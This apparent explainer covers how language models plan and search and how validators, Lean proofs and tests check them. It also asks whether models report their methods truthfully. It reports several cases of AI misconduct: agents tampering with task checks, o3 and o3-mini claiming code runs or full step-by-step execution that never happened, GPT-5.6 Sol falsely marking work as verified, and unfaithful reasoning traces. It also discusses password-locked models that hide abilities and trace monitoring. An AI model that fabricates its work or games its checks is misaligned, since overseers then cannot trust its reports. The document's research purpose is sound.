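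If the critics are sound and have the right rules, every plan the loop returns is valid. But the loop finds a valid plan only if the model suggests one. Fifteen failed guesses at the jug puzzle therefore wouldn't show that it has no solution, and the loop would stop at a valid eight-move plan even though a six-move plan exists.

With VAL as the critic, models solved 82 percent of Block World problems and 70 percent of problems in Logistics, a package-delivery domain, within 15 rounds. They solved only about 10 percent on a version of Block World with disguised names, because they rarely suggested a plausible plan. On a travel-planning test, GPT-3.5 Turbo had reached 0.7 percent with the best prompting methods, and the loop between model and critic raised success about sixfold.

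Kambhampati and colleagues admit that an ordinary planner is far more efficient on any problem it can handle. They intend the loop for problems with requirements that are hard to express in a planner's language, such as a traveller's preferences. Separate critics are useful there because people can add one for the budget and another for the timetable without building a complete planner.

Later results count against their broader claim that language models can't plan by themselves. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) claimed that better prompting could beat earlier results obtained with outside verifiers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has since solved more competition-style problems in text than a leading planner. But Gemini failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and a user without a validator would have had no reliable way to tell which ones.

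In one *SokoBench* (2026) setup, people supply verified rules for Sokoban and the model writes only the description of each puzzle, as in LLM+P. A parser checks whether the model's file is well formed and returns the result to the model. This division of work keeps the model's mistakes out of the rules, but a well-formed file can still put a box on the wrong square. The planner would then return a correct solution to a different puzzle, so the final check should use the original puzzle rather than the model's description.

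### How well GPT-4 checked its own answers

A search system would be simpler if the model could check its own solutions. Checking a solution to a hard puzzle usually takes a computer much less work than finding one, and many researchers expected the same to hold for language models. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 on several types of problem, with 100 problems of each type. One type was graph colouring, where linked points must have different colours. In one setup, GPT-4 criticised and revised its own answers for up to 15 rounds. In others, a sound validator did the checking.

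| Problem | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Validator says right or wrong | Validator gives the first error | 15 separate attempts and a validator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Block World | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Block World, disguised | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Self-checking made GPT-4 worse on three of the four types. In graph colouring, the main cause was that GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its checking, it wrongly rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so in the loop it would often replace a right answer with a wrong one. Its overall accuracy as a checker of colourings was 72.4 percent, lower than the 76.4 percent it would have scored by rejecting everything, since 382 of the 500 colourings were wrong.

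GPT-4 also sometimes calculated that an expression equaled 24 and still marked it wrong. Given expressions that equaled 24, it calculated the value correctly for 81.6 percent but judged only 79.1 percent to be correct.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the detail in the feedback hardly matters, and that most of the gain comes from having many guesses and a sound validator. This conclusion fits three rows of the table but not the row for ordinary Block World, where naming the first error raised the score from 60 to 87 percent. Such feedback probably helps most when the model is good enough at the puzzle to use it.

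If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the Game of 24, with p at 5 percent and k at 15, that gives 54 percent. GPT-4 reached only 28 percent, which suggests that it had almost no chance of solving some puzzles however often it tried. The extra attempts barely helped without a validator, since choosing the most common of 15 answers solved just 6 percent of puzzles. A correct answer that appears only once loses that vote.

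These figures are for GPT-4, and newer models that reason at length may check their work much better. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025), which trains models on feedback from VAL, still leaves accurate self-checking to future work. Even a more careful model could approve a wrong answer if it misread the puzzle. If it thought the jugs had litre marks, for example, it would approve (1,4) for the same reason it proposed it. Writing its own validator wouldn't help if the validator contained the same misreading.

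### Proofs that cover every puzzle of a kind

A proof can show that a program is correct for every instance, which no finite set of tests can do. Two research groups recently used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write such proofs in Lean, the language GPT-5 used for its logic proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, had a language model write one program per planning domain, along with a proof that the program solves every valid problem in that domain. Earlier Python programs of this kind had solved every test problem in 14 domains, but experts had to analyse them by hand to show that they always work. The new system starts from an outline of a known strategy, which the model turns into a Lean program. The plan validator VAL checks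 the program's plans on example problems before the model attempts a proof.

The model produced a program and an accepted proof for 12 of 13 domains. For some of the harder domains, it first replied that a proof was too complex. It did better when it could sketch the proof, leave parts unproven and fill them in one at a time.

The theorem applies only to problems that meet conditions set by people. In the Spanner domain, for example, there must be at least as many spanners as nuts, and the path must not loop back on itself. Without conditions that make every problem solvable, the theorem would be false. The theorem doesn't guarantee the shortest plans. A program can also satisfy it without searching, since a simple rule is enough in a domain like Spanner.

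LeanPlan, from Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, does search, and it proves that the plans it finds are shortest. GPT-5.6 Sol writes a heuristic for A* and a proof that it never overestimates the remaining distance. To avoid reasoning about whole plans, the model proves two simpler facts:

- At a goal, the heuristic h is 0.
- One move lowers h by at most 1.

Each move lowers h by at most 1, and h is 0 at the goal, so h is at most n at the start of any plan with n moves. This includes the shortest plan, so h never overestimates the number of moves needed.

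For the lift puzzle Miconic, the heuristic counts two actions for each waiting passenger (boarding and leaving), one for each passenger already in the lift, and one for each floor where the lift still has to stop. Suppose the lift is on floor 1 and one passenger is waiting on floor 3 to go to floor 5. The estimate is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, which matches the four actions needed (go to floor 3, board, go to floor 5, leave). With more passengers the estimate may be too low, but the proof shows that it is never too high.

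GPT-5.6 Sol produced an accepted heuristic and proof for all 13 domains that Pereira and colleagues tried. On 900 problems from a 2023 planning competition, LeanPlan found shortest plans for 281, while Scorpion, a leading planner for shortest plans, found them for 221. On 270 problems from three new domains, LeanPlan solved 67 and Scorpion solved 51. The proofs therefore came with no loss of performance, although both planners left most of the problems unsolved.

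LeanPlan also checks whether each new problem meets the assumptions behind the proof. This check found a mistake in one of the competition's training problems, which listed a tile as clear although a robot stood on it. Pereira and colleagues point out that their proofs don't cover unsolvable problems, so if LeanPlan finds no plan, the user has no machine-checked guarantee that none exists.

Lean's kernel only checks that a proof establishes the theorem as written, so a model could cheat by changing the theorem or assuming what it has to prove. Stein and colleagues therefore require the exact original statement, reject new notation and extra assumptions, and rebuild the finished proof from scratch. Pereira and colleagues have a separate program recheck everything the model leaves behind, because they don't count its report of success as evidence. Neither precaution can show that the formal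 rules match the intended puzzle. If the rules for a jug puzzle mistakenly allowed one-litre pours, a proof that used them would still be valid in Lean.

### Tests that show how a program works

A validator accepts the six-move jug plan whether the program searched for it or simply printed it. Changing the target from 4 litres to 1 separates three programs that give the same answer to the original puzzle:

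| Program | Result for 4 litres | Result for 1 litre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prints the known answer | Valid, 6 moves | Wrong |
| Keeps filling the large jug and pouring into the small one | Valid, 6 moves | Valid, 8 moves |
| Breadth-first search | Valid, 6 moves | Valid, 4 moves |

The shortest plan for 1 litre is to fill the small jug, pour it into the large jug, refill the small jug and top up the large one. The fixed rule always starts with the large jug and takes twice as many moves. A test that accepted any valid plan would miss this difference, so changing the values is most informative when the test also scores the number of moves. The scheduling experiments went further by using placeholders to hide the values until the program ran.

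Borazjanizadeh and colleagues built SearchBench with software that can generate new solvable puzzles, so published answers won't match them. The benchmark scores separately whether a solution obeys the rules, whether it reaches the goal and whether it is optimal, judged against a reference A* program. The share of correct answers alone wouldn't distinguish a program that breaks the rules from one that stops just short of the goal.

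Counting visited states gives more direct evidence of search. If the test supplies `next_states` and records each call, the breadth-first program makes 13 calls before it returns the plan for 4 litres. A program that prints the answer needs none, and one that follows the fixed rule needs at most one per move. Counting the new states at each distance from the start can show an error that the total misses. The program that can't fill the large jug still reaches all 16 states, but it finds only one state after one move instead of two.

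Counting the states a program visits can't identify its algorithm for certain, since A* with a good heuristic may visit hardly more states than a fixed rule. The count also doesn't show that the program used what it found. A program could explore all 16 states and then print an answer copied from the trace. Changing the target would reveal the copying, so the two tests work best together.

### Keeping the validator out of reach

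All these checks depend on the puzzle and the validator staying as the researchers wrote them. An agent that can run shell commands may be able to alter either, and *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) documents agents interfering with the checks on their tasks. The validator should therefore run outside the agent's sandbox, with its own copy of the rules and the starting state, and accept only a list of moves from the agent. The tool log and any count of visited states need the same protection, because an agent that can edit them can change the evidence of how it found the answer.

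## Whether models report their method reliably

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how it solved the jug puzzle, and it replies that it ran a breadth-first search in Python and found that six moves is the minimum. The tool log shows whether any code ran. If none did, the model may still have searched breadth-first in its trace, which a reader could check from the order of the states there. If the model answered "6" in a single pass and described its method afterward, only a study of the network's internal computation could confirm the description.

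| Self-report of method | What can check it | What the check leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I ran a program" | The tool log | Whether the program did the searching |
| "I searched breadth-first" | The order of states in the trace | Any searching the model didn't write down |
| "I worked it out internally this way" | Experiments on the network | Computation that the experiments can't detect |

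False reports also have different causes. A model may fabricate an event, such as a program run that never took place. It may explain its answer after the fact by describing a sensible method that leads to the same result but isn't necessarily the one it used. Or it may no longer have access to its reasoning, because some chat systems drop the reasoning trace after each reply. Keeping the trace would fix this last problem, but it wouldn't stop a model from inventing a program run.

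### Claims to have run code

The best-known case of fabricated program runs comes from *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*, published in April 2025 by the nonprofit research lab Transluce. Transluce tested a version of OpenAI's o3 that could not run code and found that it often claimed to have done so. The testers first noticed this while testing by hand, then used other language models to converse with o3 and produce more examples. In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number, and o3 gave a number it claimed to have tested with a Python program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 attributed the error to a copying mistake. In another conversation, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop.

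Transluce suggested several causes. Training that rewards only correct final answers doesn't reward a model for reporting that it couldn't carry out a step. A model trained with tools may also describe using them when it has none. And o3 had no access to its reasoning from earlier replies, so when users asked about its method, it could only guess or respond that the information was unavailable. The tests didn't distinguish between these causes.

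The second cause is plausible because the released o3 did have such a tool. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (a developer's report on how it tested the models) describes both models as running Python during their reasoning. The sentence "I checked this in Python" could therefore be true in ChatGPT and false in Transluce's test, and a reader couldn't tell which from the wording.

Models also make false claims about programs they were supposed to simulate. Halstead and Westover told o3-mini to carry out an algorithm exactly on the number 6,340,427, which is 1861 × 3407. According to the summary of its trace, the model made some quick checks and noticed that it had skipped steps against its instructions. Because it was confident in its answer, it decided to tell the user that it had followed every step. Lack of access to its own method can't explain this false claim, because the model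 had just noted that it skipped steps.

Halstead and Westover say they picked the example because it was so blatant. But o3-mini's responses to the same prompt often included an assurance that it had skipped nothing, and it consistently failed to find the factors. One line of the prompt described the number as a test with a prime, which might have misled the model, but removing the line made no significant difference. The wrong answer is evidence against the assurance, because even trial division by 3, 5, 7 and so on reaches the factor 1861 at the 930th division. A run that skipped no divisions and made no errors would have found it.

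Newer models seem to misreport their work less often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresents what work it has completed about 30 percent less often than GPT-5.5 does. To get this estimate, OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, had Sol rewrite the last reply, and used software to label the results. The 30 percent is a relative reduction, and it covers a broad category that includes more than false claims about running code. OpenAI also tested many kinds of misbehaviour without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the changes it reports could be due to chance.

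One incident in the same card shows why a tool log isn't always enough. While working inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to state that an equation had been "computed and verified". According to the company's monitoring software, Sol knew this was false. When someone challenged the claim, Sol found that its script set the result to the known target, and that the integral it had cited never produced that value. Like the program that prints "Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3", the script output an answer it hadn't computed. A log entry showing that the script had run would have supported Sol's claim, and only reading the code revealed that it was false.

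A reasoning trace can also be misleading when a model's tools are broken or its coding task is impossible. In some of OpenAI's tests of these situations, a second model reads only the trace and tries to predict whether the tested model will disclose the failure. This was harder to predict from GPT-5.6 Sol's traces than from those of GPT-5.5, which more often wrote that it would answer as though the changes had been made. In the cases the second model missed, Sol recognised that its tools were unavailable but often treated the problem as temporary, considered workarounds or even planned to be transparent. Its final reply could then present unverified work as finished. A checker has to compare the reply with the log to catch this.

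The most recent figures cover far more than false reports of method. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### Claims about the search algorithm

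If a model searched in text, there is no program to read, but each search algorithm produces states in a characteristic order. For logical proofs, Opedal and colleagues define a search trace as the proof steps in the order the algorithm adds them to its queue. In the jug puzzle, breadth-first search adds both (3,0) and (0,5) before any state two moves from the start.

Suppose a model writes (0,5), (3,2), (0,2), (2,0), (2,5), (3,4) and calls this a breadth-first search. A breadth-first search would also have visited (3,0), so the model has written out only the solution. The false label matters because only a full search would justify saying that six moves is the minimum. A claim of depth-first search is much harder to refute from a short trace, because the same six states would be a valid record of a depth-first search that happened to pick the right move every time.

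In the blog post *Can AI solve a maze?*, by the developer fffej, a model claimed to use depth-first search but apparently did something else. fffej had Claude write a maze generator and the software for moving through a maze. Claude then had to find the exit using only one command to look and another to move. Haiku, the smallest version, was told to keep a map so that it wouldn't repeat itself. In its reasoning, it claimed to be doing a depth-first search while it wandered over ground it had already covered. This is one developer's anecdote, based on a handful of runs, and the post gives no model version numbers.

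A depth-first search of a maze has to back out of every dead end, so retracing steps doesn't by itself refute a claim to have searched depth-first. A 10 × 10 maze without loops has 99 openings between its cells, and a depth-first search goes through each at most twice, for a maximum of 198 moves. Opus, the largest version, was back at the start after 50 moves when it had no instruction to keep a map, which could happen in a depth-first search if the first branch led nowhere. Going through the same opening a third time would refute the claim, and fffej's description of Haiku as "endlessly exploring the same paths" suggests that this happened often. Counting the passes through each opening would have shown whether it did.

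With the instruction, Opus kept track of coordinates and unexplored branches and reached the exit. In its closing message, it credited "systematic depth-first exploration with backtracking", but its account of the route was unreliable. The map showed the square (3,−7) in two places, and the list of moves had a gap in the middle, so a validator couldn't have replayed it.

Researchers have built better tools for extracting searches from traces, but mostly to study how models search, not whether they describe their searches correctly. *TsuGO* (2026) uses life-and-death problems from the board game Go, in which the player must work out whether a group of stones can survive. The prompt suggests no method. Software turns each trace into a tree of timestamped moves, then measures how much of the tree lies under each first move, how deep the search goes, and how often the model returns to a first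 move it had left.

Those measurements could directly test a model's report of its method. A strict depth-first search finishes with one first move before it starts the next, so it never jumps back. A breadth-first search returns to each promising first move every time it goes one level deeper. A model that claims to use depth-first search but keeps returning to earlier first moves is misreporting its method.

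The shape of the search tree in a model's trace can also show that a claim of thoroughness is false. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) rebuilt these trees for a two-player game and counted the moves at each depth. For every model, the count was highest at depth one (the model's possible first moves) and lower at depth two (the opponent's replies). For most models, it fell quickly after that. A full search would have more moves at depth two than at depth one, since each first move usually allows several replies. If a model with a trace like these claims to have written out every reply, the claim is false.

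Even researchers can label a trace's method only approximately. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares reasoning models' traces for one maths problem with classical algorithms. It describes one trace as closer to best-first search, with a few backtracks around the key steps. But all the traces it examines contain repetition and steps that don't follow from the previous one, which no textbook algorithm would produce.

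Even a model trained on a known algorithm can describe its method inaccurately, because it doesn't always follow the algorithm. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) trained models on written solutions to shortest-path problems. Some solutions used efficient dynamic programming, which solves smaller subproblems first and reuses the results, and others used inefficient sequences of depth-first moves. The researchers then measured how often the models repeated steps, skipped subproblems or extended a path that wasn't the best so far. Models trained on the efficient solutions still sometimes extended such paths, and models trained on the inefficient ones learned to avoid this faster. If a model from the first group reported that it used dynamic programming, the report would be roughly right but would leave out some errors.

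A model may have considered a step that is missing from its text. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) trained models on CountDown, a game similar to the Game of 24 in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. Training on shortened search traces taught the model to do part of the search without writing it out, and it performed just as well. Researchers can therefore use the order of states in a model's text to refute a claim about what it wrote, but not to fully determine what it considered.

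### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The clearest evidence on claims about unwritten computation comes from arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network out of "features", patterns of activity that often match a recognisable idea. They could then trace which features influenced which others on the way to an answer.

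Claude added 36 and 59 using two routes at once. In one, it used the numbers' rough sizes to estimate a sum near 92. In the other, it used only the last digits and a kind of memorized addition table to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. These steps are correct arithmetic, but nothing in the traced computation carried a 1. When the researchers traced the answer in that same conversation, they found the same two routes.

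Claude seems to have constructed its explanation after the fact because it had no record of the two routes it used to add, so there is little reason to call its answer a lie. Lindsey and colleagues point out that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process that adjusted its internal weights. Nothing in training forced its explanation to match its method.

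The last-digit feature also affects what Claude writes, so the account doesn't apply only to the substitute network. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is active when Claude completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because the year before the journal began was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", Claude predicted 1998 instead.

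Other models may add differently, but apparently they don't use the school method either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. The models seem to add by rotating one number's position by the amount of the other, much as a hand on a ten-hour clock that starts at 6 and moves nine places ends at 5.

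Written reasoning can misrepresent internal computation too. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a calculation that included the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly. In one run, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and the researchers saw no sign of a real calculation. In another, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The problem multiplied the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backward, dividing 4 by 5 and giving 0.8 as the cosine. The actual value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude's working changed to match it. When they repeated the test with the square root of 0.64, which Claude could calculate, it kept getting the right answer.

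These are selected successes. The method gave useful insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it revealed only a small part of what the network did. It also takes the network's attention patterns as given, which is a serious gap for search problems because Saparov's small transformers relied on attention to combine their sets of reachable vertices.

The addition study therefore doesn't show how Claude would search for a jug solution, but the reason for the mismatch probably applies there too. Textbooks and websites are full of descriptions of breadth-first search, so a model can describe it fluently whether or not it has used it. If a model answers "6" in one pass and then describes a level-by-level search, that description is no better evidence of its method than Claude's description of carrying the 1. The attempt to find breadth-first search inside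 Llama makes such a claim even less likely to be true, at least for that model.

The same study does show that a model can consider alternatives it never writes down. Before Claude began the second line of a rhyming couplet, it already had features active for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". Suppressing those features changed the word that ended the line. Claude wrote only one of the two words, so a reader could not have known about the other. The researchers found such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

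### Hints that models use without mentioning

The cosine example is one of a series of experiments in which researchers put a hint in a question and check whether the model reports using it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct choice was always "A". The models then chose A more often on new questions. In another setup, the user suggested a wrong answer, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models justified their wrong answers with ordinary arguments and almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion.

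An Anthropic team applied the same idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They asked each question with and without a hint and looked at the cases where adding the hint switched the model to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Both rates were higher than the older models' rates, but most of the traces still left out the hint that had evidently decided the answer.

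In OpenAI's 2026 tests, which model was more open about a hint's influence depended on the kind of hint. When a patient suggested a diagnosis, GPT-5.6 Sol often connected the suggestion to its own conclusion, while GPT-5.5 tended to present the same conclusion as if it had reached it independently. But when a user suggested an answer to a moral question, GPT-5.5 was more open, and Sol often reasoned about the question without mentioning the user's influence. OpenAI found that Sol's shorter traces explained part of the difference on moral questions. A model's openness on one test is therefore a weak predictor of its openness on another.

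A trace can also overstate what influenced an answer, so a trace that names an algorithm doesn't prove that the model used it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.4 often cited a hint and appeared to use it, although the scoring software classified the hint as having no effect on the answer. OpenAI thinks the scoring probably missed subtle effects, but it couldn't rule out that the model had overstated the hint's role.

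Search puzzles offer many opportunities for this kind of influence. A user might add, "I think it takes eight moves," and a model could build its plan around that number but present it as the result of a full search. The jug puzzle has a legal eight-move plan, so the answer could pass a validator that only replays moves. To detect the influence, researchers would have to ask again without the remark or with a different number.

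### Evidence that models know something about themselves

Several studies have found that models can report some facts about themselves better than an outsider could guess. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict details of their own behaviour in imagined situations, such as whether the second letter of their answer would be a vowel. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model could, even when the second had been trained on examples of that behaviour. This worked on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

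Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a report of method in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o to make choices, for instance between flats, according to hidden weights on features such as light and noise. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. When the researchers asked how much each feature mattered, the model's answers tracked the weights it had learned, and further training in giving such reports made them more accurate.

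In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey tested whether models can notice a change made directly to their internal activity. He inserted the pattern for a concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time under the best conditions, and models rarely claimed to notice anything when he had inserted nothing. They could not have done this without some access to their own internal state.

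None of these results involves a multi-step procedure. A weight on noise is one number and an inserted concept is one idea, but a report of a search has to give the states the model considered, their order, and why it dropped some of them. Lindsey's models also missed the inserted concept most of the time, and reports that unreliable would be of little use for a single puzzle. Still, the results count against the view that everything a model says about itself is imitation. Plunkett's result also suggests an experiment that nobody seems to have tried on puzzles. Researchers could train one model to pick the entity with the fewest options first and another to take entities in name order, then ask each which rule it follows.

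### When the answer depends on the trace

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives a good reply to the hint experiments. A hint such as "the answer is A" takes no work to use, so the model doesn't need to write about it. METR repeated the experiments with hints that were too complicated to use without written working, and found that models that used them almost always showed the working. On this view, traces are unreliable about easy steps but fairly reliable about hard ones.

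OpenAI's tests gave broadly similar results. A second model that could read the first model's trace was much better at inferring what the first was doing than a model that saw only the first model's actions and final reply, and longer traces generally made this easier. OpenAI scores the second model by multiplying the share of real cases it flags by the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag, so a model that flags everything scores zero.

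A model's trace should show much of its method when a search problem is too large to solve without written reasoning. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.4 could look only about seven steps ahead on star-shaped graphs. If a model solves an unfamiliar sliding-tile puzzle that needs 30 moves, and no code ran, it probably did much of the search in the trace. This argument is weak for the jug puzzle, because a model could remember the solution. Researchers who want to learn a model's method from its trace should therefore use puzzles well beyond what it can solve in one pass.

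Even on a hard puzzle, this argument applies only to the intermediate states, so they deserve more trust than the model's summary of its method. The model may have used the states in a long trace and still be wrong when it says at the end that it did a "systematic breadth-first search".

Researchers can test whether the written states matter by changing them. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* edited a model's trace, gave it back as if the model had written it, and let the model add only a final move of at most 64 tokens. If the move changes when the analysis of one branch changes, the model was relying on that analysis. If the move stays the same, the model may have chosen it some other way, or the rest of the trace may have supported it well enough. In the jug problem, an editor could replace (2,5) with (1,5) near the end of the trace and see whether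 the model still claims to reach (3,4).

A more worrying possibility is that a model might learn to shape its trace for the reader. OpenAI measures this ability by asking models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, and considers a low success rate reassuring. In traces of about 5,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 1.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.7 percent for GPT-5.4. The rate has risen but is still very low, so deliberate disguise is unlikely to explain most misleading traces today.

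Outsiders can't run these checks on models whose developers release only a summary of the trace. *TsuGO* analyses such summaries as observable records, not as complete reasoning. The summaries still show candidate moves and changes of direction, but their step counts aren't comparable with those from full traces. A summary may also leave out repeated states and abandoned branches, so a messy search can look orderly.

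## What the choice of method means for measuring capability

With Code Interpreter available, GPT-4o solved 18 percent of Game of 24 puzzles when given only the question and 63 percent when the prompt told it to use code. Both figures are correct, because a score describes how a model performs under particular conditions. For search problems, the conditions that matter most are the tools, the prompt, the token budget and the number of attempts.

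The score also depends on how the evaluator combines the attempts. When GPT-4 made 15 attempts at each Game of 24 puzzle, it scored 28 percent if a validator picked out any correct answer but 6 percent if only the most common answer counted. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, therefore recommends that evaluators document how they combine attempts.

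### Why the best score is a lower bound

Suppose an evaluator allows a Python interpreter, 50,000 tokens and one attempt per puzzle, but leaves the wording of the prompt open. The model's capability under these conditions is the highest share of puzzles it would solve in the long run, across all possible prompts. An evaluator who tries twenty prompts finds only the highest share among those twenty, which is a lower bound on the model's capability and may be far below it. Further failed prompts make a high capability less likely, but they don't rule it out.

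*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) makes a similar distinction. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across typical inputs for a task, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself supply the capability. The paper's example is translating single words from French, where "imitate a professional translator" is a reasonable prompt but one containing a French–English dictionary is not. In the jug puzzle, "use Python" would be reasonable, but a prompt containing the finished breadth-first search would not.

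Failed prompts are usually not enough to show that a model lacks a capability. A proof can show this, like the one by Malach and colleagues for models with a fixed memory, but nobody has such a proof for most puzzles and models.

The lower bound applies to true success rates, and a measured score can be too high by luck. Suppose all twenty prompts have a true success rate of 50 percent, and the evaluator tests each on 100 puzzles. Each score will typically be off by about 5 points, and the best of twenty independent scores will average about 59 percent. The winning prompt would still average 50 percent on new puzzles. To prevent this error, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends three separate sets of test items: two to five items for first experiments, typically 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and the rest for the final score only. It describes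 tuning on the final test items as one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

A score also stops being a lower bound on capability if the model found the answers in a file or the evaluator was too generous. Evaluators sometimes count a failed run as a success because a trivial fault seems to have caused the failure. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* warns that this can overestimate the model's capability if the fault wasn't trivial.

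### From a score to a claim about ability

Failure in text doesn't show that a model can't solve a puzzle. DeepSeek's R1 failed on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles in text but solved them with programs. Failure with one prompt doesn't show that a model can't solve a puzzle in text either. On similar puzzles, giving simple rules as hints delayed the collapse in performance until the puzzles were larger. Failure is stronger evidence of inability if it persists when the conditions change, as it did when Gemini 2.5 Pro had to write only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time.

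Success with code shows that a model can program, but not that it can search. When a breadth-first program runs, the computer visits the states, while the model has contributed the rules, the goal test and the choice of algorithm. Some successful programs don't search at all, such as the recursive program for Tower of Hanoi and GPT-OSS's hardcoded programs. An evaluator who wants to claim that a model can write search programs therefore has to read the programs or run them on changed puzzles.

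A model that solves a puzzle with code may not be able to solve it in text. On *HyperLogic*, Claude Opus 5 solved 55.7 percent of the puzzles with a sandbox and 15.6 percent in text. Success in text doesn't guarantee success with code either. GPT-4o scored 88 percent on questions about dates when it answered in text, but 64 percent when it had to answer in code.

If a model can choose whether to use code, its best possible score is at least as high as its best possible score using text alone, because it can always reason in text instead. Its actual score can still be lower, since it may write a program when reasoning in text would have worked better.

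Finally, a model's failure when nobody told it to use code doesn't show that it lacks a capability. GPT-4o's score rose from 18 to 63 percent when it was told to use code. In Greenblatt and colleagues' terms, it possessed the ability to solve many of these puzzles with an interpreter but didn't exhibit it. The instruction was a reasonable prompt because it didn't say how to search. CodeSteer's 93 percent is harder to classify because a second model directed GPT-4o, so the score belongs to the combined system.

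The 18 percent figure is still the right one for some purposes. A company whose customers will type only a puzzle into a chat window needs to know how often the model solves it from that alone. But it is a mistake to treat the figure as a limit on what the model can do.

METR (2024) deals with this case in its guidelines for getting a model's best performance out of a test. The guidelines sort failures into three kinds:

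- Spurious failures, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, have an easy fix that works on nearly every task. Evaluators should correct them.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, and evaluators should leave those that remain in the final test.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for one task that may do harm on another. Evaluators can either correct them or try to fix them on practice tasks and count whatever remains as real.

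METR lists "Attempting mental math or logic when this could be done in code" as a tradeoff. That fits the evidence, since telling models to use code raised some scores and lowered others. METR lists trouble with mental logic that the model can't avoid as a real failure. The same wrong move in Tower of Hanoi would therefore count as a tradeoff if the model had an interpreter and as a real failure if it didn't. METR presents these categories as informed guesses that it had not tested.

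The guidelines also suggest a way to notice when a model isn't doing its best. Success should be near 100 percent on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest. GPT-4o broke this pattern in multiplication by making mistakes only on mid-sized numbers, which an average over all sizes would have hidden.

### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

Evaluators can't normally tell whether an elicitation method has worked, because they don't know what the model could do at its best. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models whose best performance they knew. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For programming, they used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that imitated a 1-billion-parameter model. They then tried to recover the full ability without using the password.

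On tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths, fine-tuning on a single good example answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because each answer carries so little information. Training on examples from one part of a subject usually recovered performance on the rest, sometimes even where the researchers had used a different password for each part. Examples from a weaker model were less effective, and adding more of them didn't make up the difference.

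Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training without examples, using only whether each answer was correct. In one method, the locked model wrote 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the ability in programming but did much worse in maths, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct solution to learn from.

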